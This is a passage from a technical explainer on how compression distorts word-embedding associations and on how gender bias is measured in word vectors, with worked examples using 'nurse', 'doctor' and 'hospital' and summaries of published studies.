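When two layers are kept, the only removed layer that affects these entries is the one with singular value 0.618. In that layer, nurse has a weight of −0.85, hospital −0.53 and patient 0.85. The layer contributes 0.618 × (−0.85) × (−0.53) = 0.28 to the entry for nurse and hospital, so removing it lowers that entry from 1 to 0.72. It contributes 0.618 × (−0.85) × 0.85 = −0.45 to the entry for nurse and patient, so removing it raises that entry from 0 to 0.45.

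| | Original | Two layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor and hospital | 1 | 1.17 | 0 |
| doctor and patient | 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| nurse and hospital | 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| nurse and patient | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| guitar and concert | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| share of the squared total kept | 100% | 94.5% | 57.1% |

The compression keeps 94.5% of the squared total, but all of the error is in the medical words, and more than half of the squared error is in the single cell for nurse and patient. The cosine of "doctor" and "nurse" also rises from 0.71 to 1. With one layer, every medical association disappears, and "doctor" and "nurse" have vectors of zeros. Both versions reproduce the musical associations exactly, so a check that used only musical words would miss these errors.

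Eckart and Young's theorem concerns the total error, and *Singular Value Decomposition* (2026) stresses that this measure weights all entries alike. Budzinskiy (2023) points out in *On the distance to low-rank matrices in the maximum norm* that the theorem does not extend to the largest error at any one entry. No entry can be off by more than the first dropped singular value, which is 0.618 here. In a large table, though, that value can be far bigger than any single entry, which makes this guarantee too weak to be useful.

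Budzinskiy gives an example in which limiting the error in every entry takes far fewer components than limiting the total error to the same relative level. Suppose every word has one context of its own, with a 1 in that cell and zeros elsewhere. All the singular values are then equal, so the choice of which components to keep is arbitrary. For a vocabulary of 189,533 words, as in Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia table, a truncated SVD with 1,139 components could reproduce 1,139 of the associations exactly and erase all the others. Yet a theorem that Budzinskiy cites implies that some other table of at most that rank has every entry within 0.4 of its true value, close enough to tell the ones from the zeros. Reducing the total error to the same relative level would take about 159,000 components.

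So about a thousand numbers per word can be enough to preserve all these associations, but minimising total squared error doesn't find the factorisation that preserves them. Finding the best one is also impractical in general. *When big data actually are low-rank* (2024) notes that minimising the largest single error is NP-hard even for rank-one approximations.

### A false record or a useful inference

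The value of 0.45 for "nurse" and "patient" is wrong for this corpus, but the error cannot be detected from the vectors alone. The rebuilt table needs only two layers, so compressing it again would lose nothing and give the same vectors. A corpus whose actual associations matched the rebuilt table, including 0.45 for "nurse" and "patient", would therefore have produced the same vectors as this one.

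As a guess about the language, though, 0.45 is better than 0, because nurses do have patients and a small corpus may not mention the two together. Deerwester and colleagues wanted compression to fill such gaps, and Landauer and Dumais use an example of three houses to explain why this can work. Looking from a hill, Jack estimates that house A is 5 units from B and 5 from C, and that B and C are 8 apart. He then tells Jill, who is drawing a map, that all three stand on one straight road. The two shorter distances must therefore add up to the longest, so Jill corrects the estimates to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Knowing the right number of dimensions improves every estimate, but if the road is actually curved, the same correction makes them worse.

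Landauer and Dumais built a table from 4.6 million words of an encyclopedia for young students, with 60,768 words as rows and 30,473 short passages as columns. They compressed the table and tested the resulting word vectors on 80 multiple-choice questions from an English test for foreign students, each asking which of four words is closest in meaning to a given word. In the sample question in ACL's *TOEFL Synonym Questions (State of the art)*, the given word is "levied" and the choices are "imposed", "believed", "requested" and "correlated". The program picked the choice whose vector had the highest cosine with the given word's vector.

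On synonym questions from the TOEFL, latent semantic analysis scored 13% with two or three components, between 45% and 53% with around 300, and 16% without any compression, after a correction for guessing. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 52.7%. Keeping only two or three components erased distinctions the test needed, but the complete table did almost as badly, so reducing it to around 300 components must have removed more noise than useful information.

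They also estimated how much the program learned about words from passages that didn't contain them. To control how often a test word appeared, they replaced it with a nonsense word in a chosen number of passages, and separately varied the number of passages that contained no test words. Scores improved with more passages containing the test word and with more passages containing no test words. From these results they calculated that, for a reader aged about twelve, one more passage adds about 0.05 words to total vocabulary through the words in it and 0.15 through its effect on all other words, so three quarters of the gain is indirect.

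The synonym test results are good evidence that compression yields useful inferences on average, but weaker evidence about any single entry in the rebuilt matrix. The test checks only whether the right word ranks first among four, not whether a rebuilt entry is correct.

The mathematics of noisy tables shows when one could trust single cells. *Entrywise Eigenvector Analysis of Random Matrices with Low Expected Rank* (2017) considers a true table of low rank, of which someone sees only a random, noisy portion. For an n-by-n table with a share p of its entries visible, the largest error that SVD makes at any entry is at most on the order of

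(largest true entry + noise level) × √(log n / (n × p))

when the rank is fixed and the table is well behaved. Going from 1,000 words to 100,000 makes the last factor about eight times smaller if p stays the same. In this setting SVD would be right to overrule an observed zero. But the result assumes that the true table has low rank, which is the equivalent of Jack's straight road. Real PMI tables have far more than a few hundred components, and nobody can tell from the counts alone how many of the rest are noise.

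### Neighbours of neighbours

The invented entry for "nurse" and "patient" comes from a chain of co-occurrences in the full table, where "nurse" appears with "hospital", "hospital" with "doctor", and "doctor" with "patient". Kontostathis and Pottenger (2006), in *A framework for understanding Latent Semantic Indexing (LSI) performance*, proved that non-zero values in a truncated word-by-word table depend on such chains in the full table. They also found that larger values tend to correspond to more chains.

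The small table behaves the same way. If we include routes that double back, there are three routes of three steps from doctor to hospital, two from nurse to hospital, two from doctor to patient and one from nurse to patient. The rebuilt entries for these pairs, 1.17, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.45, rank in the same order. No route leads from doctor to concert, and that entry stays at 0. In a real corpus, "the" alone connects almost any two words, so requiring a route rules out very few pairs, and the number of routes matters more.

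Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde (2019), in *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling*, asked whether word2vec draws the same kind of inference. They illustrate it with "party" and "government" in a British corpus where the party is usually the Soviet Communist one and the government is British. The two nouns share few neighbours, since the corpus rarely calls a government communist. But "communist" and "British" are themselves alike, because both describe words such as "authorities". (Schlechtweg and colleagues call this second-order overlap, counting shared neighbours as the first order. In the terms used for word vectors so far, it lies one step beyond second-order similarity.)

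They made up word pairs in which they could control the overlap. Each of three groups had ten target words, and each target word had a thousand draws of neighbours, which in turn had a thousand draws of neighbours of their own. In one group the targets shared neighbours. In another they shared none, but their neighbours had the same neighbours. In the last there was no overlap at either step. The table gives the average cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, so 0 means that two vectors point the same way:

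| | Targets share neighbours | Only the neighbours share neighbours | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive PMI, uncompressed | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Truncated SVD | 0.34 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| word2vec | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

Positive PMI treats words with no common neighbour as unrelated, but truncated SVD and word2vec treat them as identical if their neighbours are similar enough. Oddly, both methods rated these words as more similar than words that share neighbours. Schlechtweg and colleagues suspected that their experimental design caused this, because they had given the shared neighbours nothing in common with one another. When they made the shared neighbours overlap as well, the distance between the words that shared them fell to 0.00 for SVD and word2vec and stayed about the same for positive PMI, at 0.56.

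The made-up data are an extreme case, but they show that two words can have a cosine of 1 in a compressed file even if they share no contexts. The cosine between "nurse" and "doctor" could therefore depend a good deal on sentences about neither nurses nor doctors.

In a second experiment, Schlechtweg and colleagues took a million sentences of web text (about 10 million words), extracted pairs of words that share a neighbour, and added them to the training data as if they had occurred together. A method that already infers associations from shared neighbours should gain nothing from the extra pairs. Positive PMI improved on WordSim-353 in one of three conditions, when the additions went only to words below a moderate frequency. SVD and word2vec got worse in all three, SVD by as much as 0.17. The researchers had not expected this decline, which suggests that pushing the inference further does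 harm. Without any additions, SVD had the best correlation with human ratings at 0.51, against 0.43 for word2vec and 0.41 for positive PMI. SVD has no such lead on larger corpora, so the inference is probably most useful when co-occurrence counts are sparse.

### Rebuilding a network from its vectors

A more direct test would try to recover the original data from the compressed vectors. The closest existing test uses networks instead of text. DeepWalk takes random walks through a network's nodes, treats each walk as a sentence, and learns vectors for the nodes as word2vec does for words. A variant called NetMF builds the table of positive PMI between nodes and compresses it by SVD. In *DeepWalking Backwards*, Chanpuriya, Musco and colleagues (2021) took the compressed table and the total number of links, and searched for a network whose PMI table was as close as possible to the compressed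 one.

They did this for six real networks of 986 to 10,617 nodes, including networks of blogs, emails and interacting proteins, using between 16 and 2,048 components. The rebuilt networks had nearly the same compressed tables as the originals, but their links were often quite different. With few components, the relative error in the links was close to 1. Since the original and rebuilt networks have about the same number of links, an error of 1 means that roughly half of the rebuilt links are wrong.

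Some larger structures were preserved better. A community is a group of nodes with many links inside it and few leading out, and the share of links leading out was almost the same in the rebuilt networks once there were 128 components. Some communities became even more sharply separated than in the original. The average number of steps between two nodes was also preserved. But the number of triangles, meaning three nodes that all link to one another, could be very different at low rank. This surprised Chanpuriya and colleagues because triangles are a basic measure of how tightly a neighbourhood is connected.

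An embedding can separate communities with very few dimensions. *Convergence Guarantees for the DeepWalk Embedding on Block Models* (2024) simulated a network of 600 nodes in three communities, with links four times as likely within a community as between communities. An embedding with one number per node separated all three.

Good performance on a practical task doesn't show that particular links survived. Chanpuriya and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the labels of nodes, and it did almost as well with vectors from the rebuilt network as with the original ones. This held when the rebuilt links were probabilities, but accuracy fell when each link was drawn at random with its probability to give a network of definite links. By analogy, a high score on word similarity is weak evidence of whether "nurse" and "hospital" ever appeared side by side in the corpus.

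The analogy is imperfect because the walks count two nodes as occurring together when they are up to ten steps apart. Even the uncompressed table therefore partly obscures which nodes are directly linked, and this may explain some of the loss on the real networks. On simulated networks with 1,000 nodes, however, the search recovered every link when it had all the components, so the loss there clearly came from truncation.

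Seshadhri, Sharma and colleagues (2020) proved in *The impossibility of low rank representations for triangle-rich complex networks* that if dot products determine how likely each link is, a network with many triangles among nodes with few links needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to its number of nodes. The equivalent in text would be a small group of rare words that all occur with one another and with few other words.

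But the result depends on how links are computed from the vectors. *Node Embeddings and Exact Low-Rank Representations of Complex Networks* (2020) shows that a different construction can store any network exactly in 2Δ + 1 dimensions, where Δ is the largest number of links any node has. If nobody in a social network has more than 100 friends, 201 numbers per person are enough, however many people there are. This guarantee doesn't help much with text, because a common word occurs with most of the vocabulary, which makes Δ nearly as large as the vocabulary.

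### How many combinations fit

The number of dimensions limits which associations a factorisation can preserve, whichever method produces it. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) studies search engines that give each query and each document one vector and return the documents with the highest dot products. The same arithmetic applies if we replace the query with a word and the documents with context words.

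Suppose that all vectors have length 1 and that, for any choice of k contexts out of n, some word vector should score those k higher than all the others by a gap of at least 2γ. Two word vectors that pick out different sets must then lie at least 2γ apart, and only so many points that far apart fit on a sphere. It follows that

number of possible sets of k contexts ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

For a gap of 0.2, the right-hand side is 11^d. With 100,000 contexts, representing every possible set of 10 strongest associations takes at least 42 dimensions, and representing every set of 100 takes at least 329. Word vectors with 300 dimensions therefore cannot represent some sets of 100 strongest associations with that gap.

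A vocabulary of 100,000 words needs only 100,000 lists of contexts, one for each word, out of the about 10^342 possible ways to choose 100 contexts from 100,000. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which kinds of combinations will fail, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether the list for "nurse" will fail.

Another test used a collection of short texts about people and the things they like. The small version has 46 people and 1,000 queries, such as "who likes apples", each with two correct answers. Twelve dimensions were enough when the vectors were adjusted directly to fit the answers, but trained search models with up to 4,096 dimensions found fewer than 60% of the correct answers in their top two results.

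Those models clearly had enough dimensions to represent the answers, so dimension alone can't explain the failure. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) supports this with a proof that the number of dimensions needed for the best achievable quality grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that several follow-up studies attribute the failure to other causes, including failures of learning. It also finds the same shortfall on more realistic search tests. Similarly, giving word vectors enough dimensions to store a given pair doesn't mean that training will store it.

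### Which associations are likely to survive

For truncated SVD, one can estimate how an association will fare from the size of the layer it belongs to. If m words all have strength s with the same n contexts and with nothing else, they form a layer with the singular value

s × √(m × n)

The musical words have m = n = 2 and s = 1, so their singular value is 2. A theme of 100 words and 100 contexts at the same strength has a singular value of 100. Two words associated only with each other also form a layer, but its singular value is only the strength of that one association.

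In a corpus of 15 million words, PMI cannot exceed about 16.5, the natural logarithm of 15 million. A pair reaches this value if each word occurs once and they occur together. A theme of 17 words and 17 contexts at strength 1 still has a larger singular value. If the table has 300 such themes, an SVD with 300 components drops the pair and sets its cell to zero. In the table M* of Karkada and colleagues, where no cell exceeds 2, a theme of three words and three contexts at strength 1 is enough to outrank a single pair.

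Words in real text belong to several overlapping themes, so most associations weaken instead of vanishing. The association between "nurse" and "hospital" should survive fairly well, because both words occur with a large medical vocabulary that the leading components will reflect. The association between "ulterior" and "motive" is more likely to be lost, since it comes mostly from one fixed phrase. If that phrase is frequent, word2vec would probably preserve this association better than SVD does, because word2vec's objective gives frequent pairs more weight.

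Compression can also obscure exceptions to a theme. A corpus may contain few statements that penguins fly, but "penguin" appears with many of the words that surround the names of other birds, so compression will tend to raise its score with "fly". Keeping more components reduces this effect but restores the noise that hurt Landauer and Dumais's uncompressed table. Similarly, "nurse" can become linked with "women" because it shares contexts with other caring occupations, even if "nurse" and "women" rarely occur together in the corpus.

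## Whether a reading of a named relation measures that relation

A number read as the gender of "nurse" may partly measure the word's link with caring work. Gender and occupation make a good test case, because governments count how many women do each job. About 90% of American nurses are women, so a good reading should put "nurse" on the female side. It should also rank other occupations roughly by their share of women.

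Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence* that this test assumes the text reflects the job market. If women make up a larger share of the surgeons mentioned in Wikipedia than of those employed in hospitals, an accurate reading of Wikipedia will differ from the employment statistics. Even when the correlation across many occupations is high, the error for any one of them can be large.

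### Three common readings

The usual methods compare a word's association with female words to its association with male words. Researchers call the difference the word's gender bias, whether or not it is unfair.

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) introduced projection on a direction. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the reading for a word w is

w · (she − he)

and a positive value means that w leans towards "she". In practice the direction usually comes from several pairs, such as "woman" and "man", because a single difference is noisy.

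Another method averages the vectors of a list of female words, does the same for a list of male words, and subtracts w's cosine with the male average from its cosine with the female one. The Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017, averages the cosines instead of the vectors:

s(w) = average cosine of w with the female words − average cosine of w with the male words

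If each list contains one word, all three methods rank occupations identically, since w · (she − he) equals w · she − w · he. With longer lists, they differ in how they average.

The full association test compares two groups of words, such as terms from mathematics and terms from the arts. Its effect size is

d = (average s of one group − average s of the other) / (standard deviation of s over both groups)

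To get a p-value, the researcher shuffles the words between the two groups many times and counts how often a random split gives a larger gap. For groups of equal size, d cannot exceed 2. It reaches 2 when all the words within each group have the same score, however small the gap between the groups. A value near 2 therefore means the groups separate cleanly, but the associations may still be weak.

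The result also depends on which words are chosen. Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, measured how close Asian surnames are to words for outsiders, such as "devious" and "bizarre", in twentieth-century American text. Using only the most frequent surnames exaggerated the result, probably because many of them belong to historical figures such as Mao. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) allows for this by repeatedly drawing random samples from its word lists and recalculating the scores.

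### Analogies that rule out the obvious answer

The best-known evidence of gender in word vectors comes from analogies, but the usual software never returns a word that was in the question. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, lifted this restriction on the word2vec vectors that Google trained on news:

| Question | Question's words excluded | Question's words allowed |
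|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

With the restriction, nobody could have got the unbiased answer "doctor", so "nurse" is poor evidence of bias.

Allowing the search to return words from the question does not make the test fair either. Accuracy on the standard analogy puzzles falls from 74% to 21%, mostly because the search returns one of those words. For example, it answers that man is to king as woman is to king, although "king" is a male word. The step from "man" to "woman" is often too short to change the nearest word, so the answer that man is to doctor as woman is to doctor does not show that "doctor" is neutral. A projection is more informative because it gives an amount instead of a single word.

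Researchers can also choose which answer to an analogy question they report. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues that reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini and colleagues had accidentally entered the question the other way round, but still found an answer among the top results that seemed to confirm the bias they expected.

### What makes "nurse" look female

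Rekabsaz and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the text lie behind a cosine. They trained word2vec and GloVe on English Wikipedia and examined 496 occupations. For each word they used the word and context vectors to rebuild a long vector with one labelled entry per context. For word2vec, the entry is

e(w, c) = σ(w · c) / √(average σ for w × average σ for c)

where w is the word vector, c is the context vector, and the averages are over randomly drawn partners. Dividing by them corrects for words that score highly with everything.

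The cosine of two such vectors is a sum over contexts, so Rekabsaz and colleagues could list the contexts that contributed most to a gender reading:

| Occupation | Contexts that push it towards female | Contexts that push it towards male |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | midwife, nurse, matron, nursing, Filipina | enlisted, surgeon, sergeant, apprenticed, electrician |
| laborer | seamstress, housewife, housework, homemaker, Filipina | apprenticed, stonemason, bricklayer, blacksmith, grandfather |
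| CEO | businesswoman, chairwoman, businesswomen, chairperson, Dellal | businessman, Lazard, billionaire, managing, banker |

None of the ten contexts for "nurse" is a basic word such as "she", "woman" or "he". "Midwife" is an occupation, and "matron" means a woman in charge of medical care. "Nurse" therefore looks female partly because "nurse" and the female words all occur near "midwife".

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that a vector mixes the property of interest with others, such as topic and style, and a cosine adds up the agreement on all of them. Suppose the first number in a vector stood for gender and the second for caring work. Let "nurse" be (0, 1), "he" (−1, 0) and "she" (1, 0.5), where the 0.5 arises because the corpus often mentions women in connection with care. "Nurse" has no gender component, yet its cosine is 0.45 with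 "she" and 0 with "he". Subtracting the second cosine from the first still gives 0.45, because the subtraction cancels only what "she" and "he" have in common.

Rekabsaz and colleagues avoid this by using first-order associations. They average e(w, c) over the female contexts only and subtract the average over the male ones. This is a rescaled version of the score for a named pair, so it requires the context vectors. They compared the readings with the share of women in 40 occupations from the US Department of Labor and 96 from the US census. Each cell below gives the rank correlation followed by the ordinary correlation:

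| Vectors | Reading | 40 occupations | 96 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive PMI | direction | 0.45, 0.49 | 0.39, 0.47 |
| Positive PMI | average cosines | 0.43, 0.46 | 0.45, 0.52 |
| Positive PMI | first-order | 0.59, 0.58 | 0.64, 0.64 |
| GloVe | direction | 0.53, 0.56 | 0.34, 0.46 |
| GloVe | average cosines | 0.60, 0.61 | 0.39, 0.51 |
| GloVe | first-order | 0.56, 0.57 | 0.42, 0.52 |
| word2vec | direction | 0.50, 0.54 | 0.58, 0.64 |
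| word2vec | average cosines | 0.55, 0.57 | 0.59, 0.65 |
| word2vec | first-order | 0.66, 0.61 | 0.67, 0.70 |

First-order readings did better than average cosines for word2vec and positive PMI, but worse for GloVe on the 40 occupations, although Rekabsaz and colleagues describe the first-order readings as consistently better. Some of the gaps are also small relative to the uncertainty with only 40 occupations. A correlation of 0.61, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.37 to 0.77.

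The first-order reading from word2vec also did better than the one from uncompressed positive PMI. Compression therefore doesn't seem to have damaged the link between gender and occupation, and may have removed some noise.

### Ratios straight from the counts

Someone who has the corpus can skip the vectors. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, measure gender with PMI. They treat the female words as one group A and the male words as another group B, and the difference between a word's two PMI scores simplifies to

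PMI(w, A) − PMI(w, B) = log [ P(w | A) / P(w | B) ]

P(w | A) is the chance that a word near one of the female words is w. Unlike a cosine, the result converts directly into a ratio of probabilities. In Wikipedia's articles from 2014, the result for "nurse" is 1.316, the natural logarithm of 3.73, so a word near one of the female words is 3.73 times as likely to be "nurse" as a word near one of the male words.

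The ratio adjusts for Wikipedia mentioning men more often. In a copy from 2021, the eight male words on the list occur 24.8 million times and the eight female words 8.4 million times. If the balance was similar in 2014, then without that adjustment "nurse" occurred only about 1.26 times as often near female words as near male ones.

The ratio also has a confidence interval. If w occurs a times near the female words and b times near the male ones, and both counts are small compared with all the words counted there, the standard error of its logarithm is about √(1/a + 1/b). If the counts behind the ratio of 3.73 were 126 and 100, the 95% interval would run from 2.9 to 4.8. With a tenth as much text, it would run from 1.6 to 8.6. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats every occurrence as independent, and one long article about a nurse can contain dozens of occurrences.

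To test the measure, Valentini and colleagues used the share of women in various occupations and among people with various androgynous first names:

| | word2vec | GloVe | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation for occupations | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Correlation for names | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Giving less weight to words with uncertain PMI scores raised the correlation for PMI to 0.79 for occupations and lowered it to 0.75 for names. The simple ratio does about as well as the cosines, although similar correlations don't show that the methods agree about any particular word.

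Valentini and colleagues also tested whether each occupation's score differed significantly from zero. For word2vec, they reshuffled the eight female and eight male words, and only the two occupations with the highest female scores were significant. For PMI, they used its standard errors, and most occupations were significant. They attribute the weak word2vec result to the short word lists. The tests also account for different kinds of chance, since reshuffling concerns the choice of gendered words and the standard error concerns the number of co-occurrences.

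Vallebueno and colleagues have since produced confidence intervals for GloVe. They hold the context vectors fixed, so that each word vector solves an ordinary regression on that word's row of counts, and they use the regression's errors to estimate the vector's uncertainty. They could not reliably rank the three health-care occupations nearest to "doctor". They found a stronger gender association for career and family words than for mathematics and arts words, but could not establish that it was also stronger than for science and arts words. Their method needs the original counts, so someone who has only the vectors can't apply it.

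Counts are least useful for rare pairs. If an occupation never occurs near any of the female words, its ratio is zero, and one more sentence in the corpus could change it completely. Word vectors can still place such an occupation by using its other contexts, including synonyms of the words on the lists. This indirect evidence makes the reading less specific for a common word like "nurse", but it may be the only evidence for a rare one. Valentini and colleagues acknowledge this advantage of word vectors and suggest adding synonyms and other word forms to the lists when using PMI.

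### Scores that move when the associations do not

A measure of association should give zero when there are no associations. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, tested whether gender bias metrics do this by randomly shuffling all the words in Wikipedia. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but separates it from its usual neighbours, so no occupation is more closely associated with women than with men. They made five shuffled copies, trained word2vec and GloVe on each, and averaged the results.

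The cosines still indicated gender bias. With both methods, frequent words scored as male on average, and the effect was large for words that occur more than about 10,000 times. With GloVe, rare words scored as female. The unshuffled text showed the same pattern with frequency. PMI scores leaned slightly male at all frequencies but showed no clear trend.

Valentini and colleagues suspect that the vectors record how common words are. If so, a frequent word's vector would resemble that of "he" simply because both words are common, since "he" occurs 11.8 million times in their corpus and "she" 3.5 million. They measured the effect by dividing each group's average score by the spread of scores within the group, so their figures don't show how much the score for "nurse" would change in real text. The figures still show that comparing a common occupation with a rare one requires a correction, or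 at least a check against words of similar frequency.

Frequency distorts cosines in later models too. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) studied BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence, by comparing pairs of sentences that use the same word. Among the most frequent words, people judged that 54% of the pairs had the same meaning, but a rule based on the cosine classified only 25% that way. This may be because BERT's vectors for a word vary between sentences, so the result doesn't apply directly to word2vec, which has one vector per word.

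Scores can also change when the text and its frequencies stay the same, because many sets of vectors fit the data equally well. Whitening converts one such set into another by giving every axis the same spread. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, ran ten standard association tests before and after whitening. On Google's word2vec vectors, the association of male names with careers and female names with family hardly changed, with the effect size d falling from 1.89 to 1.81. But the links between gender and mathematics or science, compared with the arts, were no longer statistically significant. Across seven models, most of them language models, 22 of 70 results gained or lost significance.

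Ono and colleagues regard the whitened results as more reliable, but the evidence for word2vec is mixed. Whitening raised the agreement of its cosines with human similarity ratings on SimLex-999 and lowered it on WordSim-353. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found that whitening the word vectors inside language models made projections agree about 20% less with human ratings. They argue that people do associate properties such as softness and kindness, and that whitening separates them. A result that holds with and without whitening, like the one for careers and family, is safer than one that depends on this choice.

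### What remains after the direction is removed

If one direction held all the information about gender, removing that direction would leave none. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested this in *Lipstick on a Pig*, using word2vec vectors from which other researchers had tried to remove gender bias. Those researchers had set the projection on the gender direction to zero for each word that isn't explicitly about men or women.

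Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most female and 500 most male words, as measured before this treatment, and used a clustering program to divide their treated vectors into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the original genders for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before treatment. A classifier trained on 1,000 strongly gendered words predicted the original gender of another 4,000 with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

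After treatment, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The treatment hardly alters the similarity of most pairs of words, so words that were associated with the same gender stay close together. Results were similar for a version of GloVe that is trained to gather gender in the last coordinate so that users can delete it. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction can measure a word's association with gender but "does not determine it". *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) cites a 2020 argument that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions.

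Projection can still be useful despite these results. The genders that the classifier predicted came from the original projections, so the projection must reflect a pattern that runs through much of the vector. It is less clear whether that pattern is gender. The 500 most male words included "rookie", "training_camp" and "knee_surgery", which suggests that much of the pattern is sport.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. The contribution from "midwife" is an error for someone who wants to know how often writers mention nurses together with women. But a program that sorts job applications could learn to prefer one group of occupations to another without using any word for a man or a woman. Gonen and Goldberg consider this the more likely route to discrimination, and a reading of zero on the gender direction would not rule it out.

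### Agreement with people's judgements

Projection works for many relations besides gender. Dolphins and alligators are similar in size but differ in danger, and a single cosine between the two words can't express both facts. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (2022), Grand, Blank and colleagues built a scale for size in GloVe by subtracting each of "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of "large", "big" and "huge" and averaging the nine differences. They then projected animal names onto it. They did the same for other features, including danger, cost and wetness, and for other categories, such as clothing, sports and cities.

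Each of 52 experiments compared the projections with ratings from 25 people. The median correlation was 0.47, and 25 of the experiments had a correlation above 0.5. In the median experiment, the projection put 65% of item pairs in the same order as the ratings, where guessing would give 50%. The ratings were consistent between people, so disagreement among raters explains little of the mismatch between projections and ratings.

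Correlations varied widely, with the highest, 0.94, for first names by gender. The correlation was −0.15 for cities by cost and −0.12 for professions by whether people do them indoors or outdoors. The method can therefore work very well, but success on one feature and category doesn't guarantee success on another. The 0.94 is also for names, which differ in gender far more obviously than occupations do.

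Both ends of the scale are necessary. When Grand and colleagues projected onto only one end, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation fell to 0.06. The vector for "big" contains much besides size, and subtracting the vector for "small" removes a good part of it. For the same reason, the cosine between "nurse" and "woman" is a poor measure of gender association unless one subtracts the cosine between "nurse" and "man".

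*Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) also found that directions from opposite words don't always work well. Adjusting each direction to fit human ratings of some words improved the directions markedly. *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity* (2025) develops this approach by fitting the order of the ratings, and uses the resulting directions to estimate ratings for unrated words.

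Even without ratings, one can check whether the word pairs that define a direction agree. If "she" minus "he", "woman" minus "man" and "daughter" minus "son" are nearly parallel, they probably reflect a common relation. Cultural Cartography's *Juxtaposing "Anchor" Terms* cites a 2023 finding by Boutyline and Johnston that this agreement predicts a direction's accuracy better than other measures of its reliability. However, agreement doesn't show what the pairs have in common. For example, female words may share an association with caring work as well as with gender.

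### Tests with a known answer

Li and colleagues recommend several kinds of test before treating a cosine as a measure of a social concept. Words with an obvious answer should score as expected. In Rekabsaz and colleagues' study, all the explicitly gendered occupations, such as "actress" and "policeman", fell on the correct side with both cosines and first-order scores. The reading should also predict facts from outside the text, as it does for the census. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, 2026) extended such comparisons to gaps in education, politics, economics and health, using Twitter posts from 99 countries and 51 US regions.

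A reading should also not respond to things irrelevant to the concept, but the shuffled Wikipedia shows that cosines respond to word frequency. Li and colleagues add that a new measure should explain something that simpler ones, such as topic or text length, do not. For "nurse", that would mean showing that its gender score is higher than expected for a word about health care.

Rekabsaz and colleagues came closest to testing the relation itself, because they changed it in the corpus. They copied every sentence of Wikipedia, swapped gendered words such as "she" and "he" in the copies, and added the copies to the original text. Every occupation then occurs equally often with both words in each swapped pair, so the correct reading is close to zero regardless of how many women and men hold that job. They also made a corpus with only half of the copies, for which the correct reading lies between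 zero and that of the original corpus.

The researchers plotted ten gender-neutral occupations that had leaned clearly female or male. With both cosines and first-order scores, all ten moved towards zero at each step and ended within the range they had defined as unbiased. Both readings therefore respond to how often an occupation occurs with women and men, even though the cosine for "nurse" also depends on midwives.

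## What can be explained without the corpus or the training procedure

Rekabsaz and colleagues could check their gender readings because they had the corpus and could retrain on an altered copy. Someone who has only a downloaded file of vectors cannot do this. The stored matrix, if it includes the context vectors, is enough to show whether a model links "nurse" with "hospital", but explaining why requires the corpus, or at least the counts, together with the training objective and its settings. A record of the individual training steps usually adds little to the explanation.

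### What each kind of access can answer

| What the investigator has | Are "nurse" and "hospital" associated? | How strongly? | Through which other words? | From which texts? | Why this approximation and not another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | Only whether they occur in similar contexts | A cosine, which may depend on the training run | Hints from neighbours and named axes | No | No |
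| Word and context vectors | Yes, in the model | Roughly, as PMI minus log k | Yes, from contexts that score highly with both | No | No |
| Co-occurrence counts | Yes, in the corpus | Yes, as a count and a PMI | Yes | No | No |
| Full corpus | Yes, in the corpus | Yes, after choosing a window | Yes | The sentences, but not their effect on the vectors | No |
| Objective and settings only | No | No | No | No | In general terms |
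| Full corpus, objective and settings | Yes, in both | Yes, in both | Yes | Yes, by estimating or retraining | Mostly |

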